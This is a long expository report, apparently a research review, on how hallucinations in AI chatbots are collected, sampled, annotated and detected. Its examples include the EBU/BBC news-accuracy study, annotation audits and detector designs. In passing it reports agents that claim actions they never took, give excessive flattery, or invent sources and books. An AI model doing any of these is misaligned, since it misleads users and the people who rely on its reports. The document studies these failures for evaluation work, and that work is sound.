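Only one of Borji's eleven categories, "factual errors", corresponds to hallucination in the usual sense. Others include humour and coding, and Borji acknowledges choosing the categories arbitrarily. The archive dates from April 2023 and describes versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced long ago, so it is now mainly a historical record.

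Le Jeune and colleagues make the most explicit argument for starting from real cases. Researchers often derive lists of AI risks from regulations, company policies and theory, and these lists may overemphasise some risks and omit failures that actually happen. The team therefore included only conversations that were at least largely public and supported by credible evidence, such as a plausible screenshot or confirmation by a reliable news organisation. Misinformation and fabrication was the largest category, accounting for more than a third of the incidents.

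This small collection was also useful as a test. Le Jeune and colleagues wrote a corrected version of each of the 68 conversations and ran both versions through tools meant to block harmful output. Three commercial services caught only 10% to 49% of the original conversations. GPT-4o, with the team's ten categories in its prompt, caught 90% and wrongly flagged about 8% of the corrected ones. They attribute the poor results partly to tools that can't check facts and tools that are poor at detecting problems spread over several messages. In one conversation, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist and then accurately described her career in its next message, so a tool that checked only the later message would find nothing wrong.

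Mittal and colleagues searched more broadly. Their first author looked through eight Reddit communities until each had yielded 15 posts about an agent that did a task in a way the user didn't want. These 120 posts were the basis for a first list of failure types. The team then gave the list to GPT-5.1 and had it search ever larger samples of posts for failures that didn't fit. The first author reviewed every suggestion. The search added six types and stopped when a round produced nothing new. Some of the final 23 types are hallucinations by most definitions, such as reporting actions the agent never took, but others are not, such as continuing to run without making progress.

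The same study gives good evidence that collections reveal types of failure that people wouldn't think of if asked. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed them, and the answers covered only 14 of the 23 types. When the researchers showed users written scenarios instead, at least one person said they had experienced each type. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had seen it, but nobody had brought it up unprompted.

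Yuan and colleagues used their types to study whether hallucinations can be useful. They gave models the text codes that chemists use for molecules, asked for descriptions in plain English, and tested whether adding these descriptions helped models predict properties such as toxicity. The 50 descriptions contained four recurring types:

- wrong atoms, bonds or other parts of the structure
- unverified uses or biological effects
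- analogies for the structure or function
- vague filler

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then labelled the rest. Two people labelled 50 of the same items, and their agreement with each other and the model was moderate (kappa 0.57). Among over 18,000 hallucinations that went with better predictions, wrong structures were the most common type. This doesn't show that wrong structures help more than other errors, since they could be just as common among the descriptions that didn't help.

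### How much reading it takes to find a type

If a share p of outputs contains a given type of error, a random sample of n outputs includes that type at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a researcher needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) outputs, or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Share of outputs with the type | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
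|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By this formula, the 50 descriptions that Yuan and colleagues read were enough to find any type that occurs in about 6% of descriptions or more. A type that occurs in 1% had only a 40% chance of appearing. DeepSeek-R1 then had to choose from a fixed list of types, so it had no suitable label for a type the first reading had missed. Mittal and colleagues faced the same problem with their first 120 posts. If these had been a random sample of posts about failures, a type in 1% of such posts would have had a 70% chance of appearing. Five of the final 23 types each make up less than 1% of the reported failures, so it isn't surprising that the later search found more types.

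The formula assumes that the reader recognises the error. If a reader notices an invented citation only half the time, p is effectively half as large, and finding a 1% type takes 598 outputs instead of 299. The same problem affects searches by a language model. In one round, GPT-5.1 searched 16,350 Reddit posts, enough for a 95% chance of including a type that appears in one post in 5,500. But when the same model sorted posts into the 23 known types, it missed about a third of the labels humans had assigned, and unfamiliar types may well be harder to spot. A round without new types could therefore mean that the list is complete or that the model missed the remaining types.

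Researchers usually want to find every type of hallucination, not just one. If ten types each occur in 1% of outputs, independently of each other, a researcher needs to read 525 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing all ten. That is less than twice the number needed for one such type, whereas a type ten times rarer takes ten times as much reading. *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) found the same pattern in simulations of interviews and documents, where the amount a researcher had to read before nothing new turned up depended more on how common the pieces of information were than on how many there were.

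**Targeted search.** A researcher who suspects where errors occur can find them much faster. Suppose a chatbot invents a source in 1% of all answers, but in 20% of answers to requests for legal citations. A researcher who reads only the legal citation answers has a 95% chance of finding an invented source within the first 14. At ten minutes per answer, checking them takes a little over two hours, compared with about 50 hours for the same chance when sampling at random from all answers.

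Targeted search also has drawbacks. The 20% figure doesn't apply to other requests, so the sample can't give an overall rate. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, researchers who always picked a source with something new to offer finished sooner, but they saw each piece of information fewer times and so had less evidence to confirm it. A single case of a type may not be enough, because it could be a fluke or the reader's mistake. A random sample needs 473 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least two cases of a type that occurs in 1% of outputs.

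The search terms can also limit what a researcher finds. Massenon and colleagues filtered app reviews for phrases such as "made up", "makes no sense" and "contradicts itself", and their list of hallucination types includes fabrication, nonsense and self-contradiction. But they also found types their keywords didn't cover, such as avatars with three hands and assistants that suddenly used slang, so the keywords didn't fully determine what they found. A sensible approach is to search for suspected types and read some random outputs to find others.

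Some qualitative researchers reject such calculations. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offered a tool for choosing sample sizes because existing advice ranged from about 2 to over 400. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, replied that the tool's quantitative logic doesn't suit exploratory research. This objection partly applies to hallucination. A formula with a fixed p assumes that types of hallucination exist before anyone reads the outputs, but researchers decide where one type ends and another begins. The formula still works well for a specific error such as citing a nonexistent book, because whether the book exists doesn't depend on anyone's categories.

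### Criteria drift

Advocates of reading outputs first believe that people can't fully know what they count as an error until they have seen some outputs, so a protocol written in advance will be wrong. This is a stronger argument for reading first than the need to find new types of error.

This argument in its current form comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a tool that helps developers create automatic checks for model outputs, and watched nine professionals use it. The standard task was to check a model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Their criteria changed as a result, which the researchers call criteria drift.

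Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs.

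This could happen with hallucinations. The previous section described a citation that fits the definitions of two types because it credits a real author with an invented paper. Someone could write both definitions without noticing the overlap until such a citation turned up.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the idea more directly. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people wrote criteria for answers to a prompt, then read three answers and revised their criteria. Drift occurred here too, as when one dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. But the experts had written many detailed criteria before they saw any answer, such as a limit on added sugar in a recommended cereal. This suggests that experts can write much of a protocol for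 factual errors in advance, and that reading answers mostly helps them fill gaps.

Szymanski and colleagues also ask whether some of the drift is overfitting, where people adapt their criteria too closely to the outputs in front of them. After reading the outputs, participants often asked for features that the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. The participants who went from "all" to "most" in the earlier study may similarly have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. An annotator who sees many slightly wrong dates could also stop counting them as errors, which would make the protocol worse.

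Other evidence suggests that people's judgements change even when their criteria don't. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the weight people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. So a changed grade doesn't always mean the grader has learned something. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated model answers over several rounds relied on superficial features, such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general impressions.

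There is good evidence that researchers should read some outputs before they settle the rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules can never be settled. Shankar and colleagues studied nine people for at most 75 minutes each, and many of the criteria were matters of preference rather than of fact, such as the date a bridge opened. Researchers can read a first batch, write the rules, and then apply them unchanged to new outputs. Mittal and colleagues did something like this when three of them discussed a small set of posts to decide what counted as a failure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for studies that use LLM judges, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning and when the researchers stopped making changes.

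Fixed rules can hide an annotator's doubts. One of Shankar's participants twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A protocol requires this consistency, but the annotator's doubt is also useful information, so it helps to give annotators a place to write it down.

### How to document an example

An example is much more useful if other people can check it and try to reproduce it. Here is what a good record might look like for the invented book about the Forth Bridge (the details are made up):

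| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | "Tell me about the Forth Bridge and recommend a book on it", with no earlier messages, system instructions or attached documents |
| Output | The complete answer, not only the sentence with the error |
| Model version | The exact version name, and whether the tester used the website or the developer interface |
| Settings | Temperature 1 (a setting for how random the word choice is), web search off |
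| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Attempts | 20 attempts, of which 6 named a book that the tester couldn't find |
| Check | No match for the title or the author in two national library catalogues, searched on 4 March 2026 |

Published collections often leave out details of how an output was produced. Records in *RealHarm* contain the conversation, its language, the hazard categories, a link to the source and a short description of the chatbot, but have no fields for the model version, the settings or the number of attempts. App reviews are even weaker evidence because they usually contain only the user's account of what the app did. To confirm a complaint about an invented spice, for example, a researcher would need the original output.

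Reporting the number of attempts helps readers judge how hard an error is to reproduce. Borji records that ChatGPT failed ten times out of ten to write a program that prints a grid of numbers in a spiral from the centre outwards, even though five of the prompts included a worked example. That is more informative than a single failure. If a model gets another prompt wrong only a fifth of the time, a reader who tries it once has an 80% chance of getting a correct answer, and might conclude that the example was fake. With ten tries, the reader has an 89% chance of seeing the error at least once.

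## The case for human annotation under a written protocol

A tester who runs one prompt 20 times and counts the errors gets an error rate for that prompt. An annotation protocol extends this to a whole population of outputs, with written rules for drawing and labelling a sample. Other people can then repeat the measurement, use it to compare systems and estimate its uncertainty.

HaluEval, a test set from 2023, is an early example. Annotators labelled 5,000 ChatGPT responses and found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%. Readers can calculate from these counts that the 95% margin from sampling alone is about 1.1 percentage points on either side. They can also learn from the published method that the researchers deliberately kept the prompts on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary use of ChatGPT, even in 2023.

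### The argument for open, repeatable tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that a good test needs all three of the properties in their title:

- Repeatable means that developers can run the test privately as often as they like while building a model. Otherwise they have to use public leaderboards for this, and a team that enters many versions can win by luck. In 2015, one team submitted 200 models to the scoring data of an image recognition contest, more than all the other entrants combined.
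- Open means that the questions, the code and the scores are public.
- Domain-contextualised means that experts in the subject help design the test from the start.

Their case study shows what can go wrong without the experts. They collected 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis, got answers from experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had a program score all the answers on 12 measures. The program rated the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. It penalized them for being denser in factual claims and for citing no sources. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, the physician said "med school". His answers were supposed to be the ground truth, so the score clearly wasn't measuring falsehood.

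This is good evidence against those 12 measures, but only indirect evidence for human annotation. The study used one physician and an old model, and the experts wrote reference answers instead of labelling the model's errors.

Openness also has a drawback, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Schmidtová and colleagues list this contamination among the main weaknesses of current benchmarks. One compromise is to publish the rules and old questions but write new questions for each round.

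Norman and colleagues also respond to the objection that experts, who often cost several hundred dollars an hour, are too expensive. They argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the experts' work for years. That is true of questions and reference answers, but someone still has to label the outputs of each new model, which is the main reason researchers try to replace annotators with models.

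### One study from sampling to rate

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, had journalists check how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They tested the free versions from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's ran on GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about today's assistants. But the method is documented well enough to follow from start to finish.

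The team started with questions that BBC audiences often searched for, added data from the EBU, and chose the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. They included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and Finland's Yle did so in both Finnish and Swedish. In total, 23 sets of 30 questions went to four assistants, for 2,760 possible responses. Journalists rated 2,709 of them, and the rest were mostly refusals, failed attempts or responses that nobody was available to rate.

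These 30 questions aren't a random sample of what people ask about the news. The prompts also began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. Gemini made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its responses, often by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspect the request may have caused this. If so, people who ask questions without such a request would see fewer of these errors.

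The 271 journalists rated each response without knowing which assistant had written it. The five criteria were accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks) and context. For each criterion, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

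Under the rules, journalists had to judge each response by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it. ChatGPT's answer in late May 2025 that Francis was pope was therefore wrong, because he had died in April. An answer that was right in May but out of date by the time a journalist read it would not count as an error.

Local knowledge helped annotators catch errors. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law doesn't regulate it at all. An annotator who didn't know Czech law could easily miss the mistake.

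Severity was more subjective. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but they had started the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called this materially inaccurate and unfair to the police, but other careful readers might consider it a minor error about timing.

Coordinators briefed the journalists with written instructions, videos and examples of both levels of severity. A team at each broadcaster then reviewed every issue rated significant, and a central team checked the data again. Reviewing the flagged issues removes false alarms. But the EBU and BBC don't describe a similar review of the responses that journalists had passed, so responses with missed errors probably stayed in the data as sound answers.

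A response counted towards the headline rate if it had a significant issue on any criterion. The last column of the table below comes from the published counts and leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
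| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The 45% includes responses whose only fault was too little context or a lack of links, so it is not a hallucination rate. The share of responses with significant inaccuracies is closer, at 17%, or 20% with misquotations. The 17% depends heavily on where journalists drew the line between minor and significant inaccuracies, and counting both raises it to 48%.

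The sourcing figure also counts hallucinations in the form of claims that the cited source doesn't support. But it combines them with responses that gave no links, so readers can't calculate a single hallucination rate from the published numbers.

The separate criteria show how the assistants failed. Gemini had by far the most responses with significant issues, but the fewest with significant inaccuracies. If misquotations count as inaccuracies, the rate is between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. Because the EBU and BBC published results for each assistant, readers can recalculate the overall share of responses with significant issues for a different mix of assistants. Without Gemini, it falls from 45% to about 34%.

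### How certain is the 45%?

If the 2,709 responses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.9 points. But they came from only 30 questions, and some questions were much harder than others. 9% of responses about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of responses about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could easily have produced a different total.

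Results also varied by broadcaster. The 23 sets of ratings, each with about 118 responses, range from 26% to 67%, a spread of 41 points. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would typically produce a spread of about 18 points, from roughly 36% to 54%. Estimating from the actual spread, with each set treated as one observation, gives a rough margin of 4 to 5 points for the overall rate, more than twice the margin from the simple calculation.

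The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have rated more strictly. The EBU and BBC accept that both could have contributed. They could have asked every newsroom to rate the same 20 English responses to separate the two effects. Their account of the method gives no agreement figure, which is the study's biggest weakness as an example of annotation by protocol.

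The comparison between assistants is more reliable than the overall rate, because every newsroom rated all four. A strict newsroom would tend to raise all four rates, so differences in strictness can't easily explain why Gemini's rate was twice as high as the next assistant's.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to make AI companies more accountable for how they handle news. The journalists didn't know which assistant they were rating, but they knew that an AI had written every response. Mixing in some answers by human journalists would have shown how often the same raters find significant issues in their colleagues' work. Maynez and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having annotators check both journalists' and models' summaries.

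### Repeating the measurement

The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, so it could compare two rounds. The share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The margin of error on this 14-point drop is about 8 points, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain it. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin of error on that drop is about 7 points, so it may be only noise.

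Even the larger drop may not mean that the assistants got better. The second round used free versions of the assistants, whereas the first used paid versions of at least three. The team also had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. This would have made the second round easier. Repeating a protocol exactly is difficult when the subject is news, but the published method lets readers see what changed.

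The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Nine months later, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, which by then covered products more than a year old.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a smaller project that is easier to repeat. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and labelled the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact publishes the questions and its benchmark answers. Asking daily shows whether a chatbot gets a question wrong every time or only on some days. The EBU and BBC couldn't measure this well because each newsroom asked each assistant each question only once.

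### Agreement depends on the task

How well annotators agree depends a lot on what they have to decide. HalluScoring (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for judging outputs against verified answers. Annotators have little room to disagree when, for example, the verified answer is 1890 and the model wrote 1896.

Summaries are harder to label, because annotators have to decide what follows from a whole document. FaithBench (2024), a set of labelled summaries, reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.68 with two labels, "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", and 0.58 with a third, "questionable". As with finer error types, an extra label gives even careful annotators more ways to disagree.

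The same people can also agree well on one question and poorly on the next. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) labelled how research papers described their annotation work. Alpha was above 0.8 for details that papers usually give explicitly, such as payment. It was lower for details that the annotators often had to infer, such as the original annotators' expertise. The average over all categories was 0.59.

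The kappa a hallucination study should reach depends on what its annotators are judging. A kappa of 0.6 would be worrying for the opening dates of bridges, but it may be about the best annotators can reach on long summaries with borderline inferences.

### Protocols in name only

The main objection to the case for protocols is that many published studies have only a minimal one, or at least don't report more. Schmidtová and colleagues checked 64 human evaluations of hallucination for ten key details, including the definition, the guidelines, the number of annotators and the agreement between them. Only 8 evaluations reported all ten, and 27 gave no agreement figure. For 11 papers, it wasn't clear what the annotators had checked the outputs against.

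Two audits from 2026 found similar gaps in language research more broadly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by models, and counted how many of 20 details each paper reported. The median paper reported 7 and none reported all 20, although the researchers gave credit for any information. Some details don't apply to every study, but the researchers would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks. On a test set, the model matched the settled human labels about as well as two people matched each other.

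| Survey | Material | Guidelines provided | Quality control reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidtová and colleagues | 64 evaluations, 2019–2024 | 72% | 34% (any method) |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 papers, 2024–2025 | About half | 22% (any procedure) |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 tasks, 2018–2025 | 34% | 19% (annotator training only) |

The figures for guidelines differ partly because the surveys covered different papers, and probably also because they used different standards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for released guidelines, which is stricter than looking for any description of the instructions.

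Researchers also seem to report agreement selectively. Among the 37 evaluations with an agreement figure, Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2. They suggest that authors with poor agreement may have left it out, perhaps because they expected reviewers to reject the paper.

Even people who study this problem find it hard to avoid. Schmidtová and colleagues didn't measure agreement on their own labels because the work took too long, though two of them rechecked all the labels. Mei and colleagues measured agreement on only five papers. For yes-or-no questions, they report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 in one passage, but 73% and 0.54 in another.

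Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a missing detail doesn't prove the researchers skipped a step. A team may have trained its annotators thoroughly and not mentioned it. Its labels could then be good, but nobody else could repeat the study, and repeatability was supposed to be a main advantage of a protocol.

Many researchers also don't calculate the uncertainty in their results. Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of papers reported statistical measures, and that none of the researchers had calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. The median sample was 170. If 20% of 170 outputs contain a hallucination, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 26%. A sample of that size is too small to reliably distinguish a model with a 20% rate from one with a 25% rate.

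### Do reporting sheets help?

One reply is that the gaps are easy to fix. Researchers can fill in a standard form such as the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which asks for the details of an evaluation. Only one of the 64 evaluations surveyed by Schmidtová and colleagues had used it. Mei and colleagues offer a shorter option, a model paragraph that covers the sample, the annotators, their training, the agreement and the analysis. Reporting these details takes little work compared with the annotation itself. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling 41 papers for their test set cost about €6,300 in staff time.

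The experience with an earlier checklist is discouraging, though. Since 2022, major conferences in the field have used the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors for the full instructions they gave annotators. Schmidtová and colleagues found that 14 of 47 papers from venues with the checklist still didn't provide guidelines. Papers from a smaller conference that wasn't formally bound by the checklist reported these details more consistently.

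Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found no clear jump in reporting after 2022. Reporting had been improving since 2018, and it improved more slowly afterwards. This suggests that a form has little effect unless reviewers check the answers, though it doesn't show that the checklist was useless. Nobody knows what would have happened without it, and authors may have adopted some of its requirements early.

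They also found that researchers describe annotation in less detail when they use it to evaluate a model than when they use it to build a dataset. Hallucination rates usually come from model evaluations, so they are likely to be among the less well-documented results.

### What disagreement can show

The other reply is that low agreement can be useful information. Schmidtová and colleagues argue that it may reflect ambiguous outputs or unstated assumptions instead of poor work, and they ask reviewers not to reject papers for it if the researchers took proper care. Mei and colleagues add that readers can't tell from an agreement figure alone whether a task is truly subjective or its instructions are unclear.

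Researchers can often tell these causes of disagreement apart by reading the disputed cases. In the invented example near the start of this report, two annotators checked 100 answers. They both flagged 15, both passed 70 and disagreed on 15. If 12 of the 15 disputes are about claims that a reader could infer from the source but that the source doesn't state, the protocol probably lacks a rule about inferences. The researchers can add one and label the answers again. If the disputes are instead about simple dates, at least one annotator is making mistakes and needs more training or time. If the annotators still disagree after discussing the answers with the source in front of them, the answers may be ambiguous.

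Publishing the disputed cases separately also prevents false precision. The rate in this example could be from 15% to 30%. Suppose a second model has 20 answers that both annotators flag and 5 that they dispute, for a rate between 20% and 25%. The first model has the lower rate if only shared flags count, but the second does if every flag counts.

Researchers can excuse careless annotation by calling a factual question subjective. If two annotators disagree about whether a bridge opened in 1890, one of them is wrong. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore want researchers to report agreement together with the steps they took to ensure quality, such as a pilot study or a test of whether annotators understood the task.

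Researchers can also make agreement look better than it is. Mei and colleagues found that some keep only the items on which all annotators agree. In the example, this would leave 85 answers and raise kappa from 0.57 to a perfect 1. The resulting hallucination rate of 18% would describe only the answers that were easy to judge.

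## The case for automatic scoring

In the EBU and BBC study, 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses. In their comparison of models as judges, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-6-sol to check 2,675 responses against source texts, which cost $10.97 and took about two seconds per response. The cheapest judge they tested did the same task for nine cents. The journalists' task was harder because they rated five criteria and had to look things up, but this explains at most a small part of the difference in cost.

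### What cheap scoring makes possible

With a detector, researchers can score many more outputs than the 170 in a typical human evaluation. If the hallucination rate is 20%, the margin of sampling error is about 6 percentage points with 170 outputs and about 0.25 with 100,000. Researchers could also divide the 100,000 outputs evenly among 50 subjects and still have a margin of under 2 points for each. A larger sample doesn't reduce the detector's own errors, though, and correcting for those takes human labels.

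Companies can also repeat the test for every new model. OpenAI scored three successive models on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8%. Some of this change may be noise, but a company that paid for one large human study a year would have missed the rise.

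A detector can also check an answer before the user reads it. A human study can show that 5% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented source, but it doesn't help a user find out whether the source in a particular answer exists.

Automatic tests are also easy to repeat until the result looks good. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford critics of OpenAI's Astra card, told Fortune (2026) that companies can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions and that this helps their marketing. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 4.2% and a company tests it ten times, each time on 500 new responses. The lowest of the ten results would typically be about 2.8%, even though the model hadn't changed. Publishing the number of runs would solve this problem.

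### Checking claims against evidence

There are five main kinds of detector. Two sentences from the invented reply about the Forth Bridge are enough to show how they differ:

> It opened in 1896. Margaret Ainslie tells its full story in *Rivets and Rain*.

The year should be 1890, and the book doesn't exist.

The most direct approach imitates a human fact-checker:

1. A language model splits the text into claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. "It opened in 1896" becomes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1896". The second sentence becomes two claims, that Ainslie wrote a book called *Rivets and Rain* and that it is about the bridge.
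2. A search program retrieves passages about each claim from the web or a fixed collection, such as Wikipedia.
3. Another model compares each claim with the passages. This is often a natural language inference model, which researchers train to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The program adds up the results. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, reports the share of claims that the evidence supports.

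Any passage with the right date contradicts the first claim. The search finds nothing on the book, so the method marks the other two claims as unsupported. Because the evidence comes from outside the model, it can catch a false claim even if the model repeats it every time, unless the retrieved pages contain the same mistake.

Automatic scoring can fail at any step. If splitting, searching and comparing each work for 95% of claims, and the failures are independent, all three work for only 86%.

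In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Q², a variant that turns the output into questions. From the first sentence, Q² might generate "When did the Forth Bridge open?", find the answer 1890 in the source, and compare it with the 1896 in the output.

### Labelling tokens against a source

If the model was summarising a document or answering from one, no search is needed. A token classifier takes the document and the answer and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Its developers train it on answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. They then choose a threshold, say 0.5, and join neighbouring tokens above it into a span.

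If the source is the short encyclopedia article from the earlier example, which gives the opening year but doesn't mention books, a good classifier would flag "1896" and most of the second sentence. Because it checks only against the article, it would also flag a real book that the article left out, and it would miss the error in "1896" if the article had the same mistake.

### Asking another model

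An LLM judge gets the answer to be scored, a definition of hallucination and usually the user's question. The researcher can also supply a source or let the judge search the web. The judge then writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Judges are popular partly because a researcher can change the definition by editing the prompt, whereas changing it for a classifier requires new training data.

Without a source or a search, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. It would probably catch "1896", since the right date appears on many web pages. It might also flag *Rivets and Rain* because it has no record of the book, but it might flag an obscure real book for the same reason. If the judge and the tested model were trained on similar data, they may have learned the same error, and the judge would miss it.

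Decision models are a new and cheaper kind of judge. They choose from a fixed list of verdicts instead of writing text, and return a probability for each verdict. For example, one might return 0.9 for "hallucinated" and 0.1 for "not hallucinated".

### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach uses the model's own outputs as the reference. If a model has learned a fact well, it should give the same answer each time, while its guesses should vary. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore samples several more answers to the same question and measures how well they support each sentence of the original answer.

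Suppose five new replies all give 1896 as the opening year, but each recommends a different nonexistent book. The program flags the sentence about *Rivets and Rain* because none of the replies supports it. It misses the wrong year because the model repeats that mistake in all five.

In *HalluScan*, a comparison of six detection methods, Cherif (2026) uses a simple measure of agreement between two replies. A program splits each reply into claims, then divides the number of shared claims by the total number of distinct claims across the two replies. Two replies with eight claims each, seven of them shared, have nine distinct claims, so their agreement is 7/9, or 0.78.

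**Semantic entropy.** Different wording can make two answers look inconsistent when they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced, deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning, so that "1896" and "in the year 1896" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The five answers about the year form one group, so H = 0. The five books form five groups with a share of 0.2 each, so H = ln 5, or about 1.61. A program flags answers with high entropy.

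But five answers that each named a different real book would also have an entropy of 1.61. The method works best for questions with one right answer and gives false alarms when many answers are acceptable.

### Probing the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. They run thousands of statements with known answers through the model and record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that

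probability of being false = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. Cherif cites work by Azaria and Mitchell in which probes could detect when a model was generating false claims.

To check the reply about the bridge, the probe would read the activations at the end of each sentence. This adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. The probe needs labelled statements for training, but no reference when it checks a reply. It might flag the book if the activations differ when a model makes something up. But if the model has firmly learned that the bridge opened in 1896, the activations may look just like those for a true date. Outsiders can't use probes on models such as GPT-6 or Claude, because the companies don't release the weights.

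| Detector | Needs a reference? | Fabricated error (the book) | Inconsistent error (the year) | False claim repeated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Yes, retrieved evidence | Found as "no support" | Found if the search returns the date | Found, unless the evidence has the same mistake |
| Token classifier | Yes, a supplied text | Found, along with true additions | Found if the text gives the date | Found if the text covers it |
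| LLM judge without search | No | Sometimes found | Found if the judge has learned the date | Missed if the judge has learned the same mistake |
| Repeated answers | No, only more outputs | Found if the invention varies | Found if the date varies | Missed |
| Activation probe | Only for training | Sometimes found | Sometimes found | Often missed |

Claim checking and LLM judges with web access are the best fit for open questions about the world, because the other methods either need a supplied text or are likely to miss mistakes the model makes consistently. Repeated answers and probes are still useful where no good reference exists.

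### What developers publish

OpenAI relies mainly on LLM judges, sometimes counting false claims and sometimes counting responses that contain an error. In May 2026, Peters reported in *The Verge* that, by OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. It made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for errors. In August, OpenAI counted responses with at least one factual error, which were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts from the same three fields.

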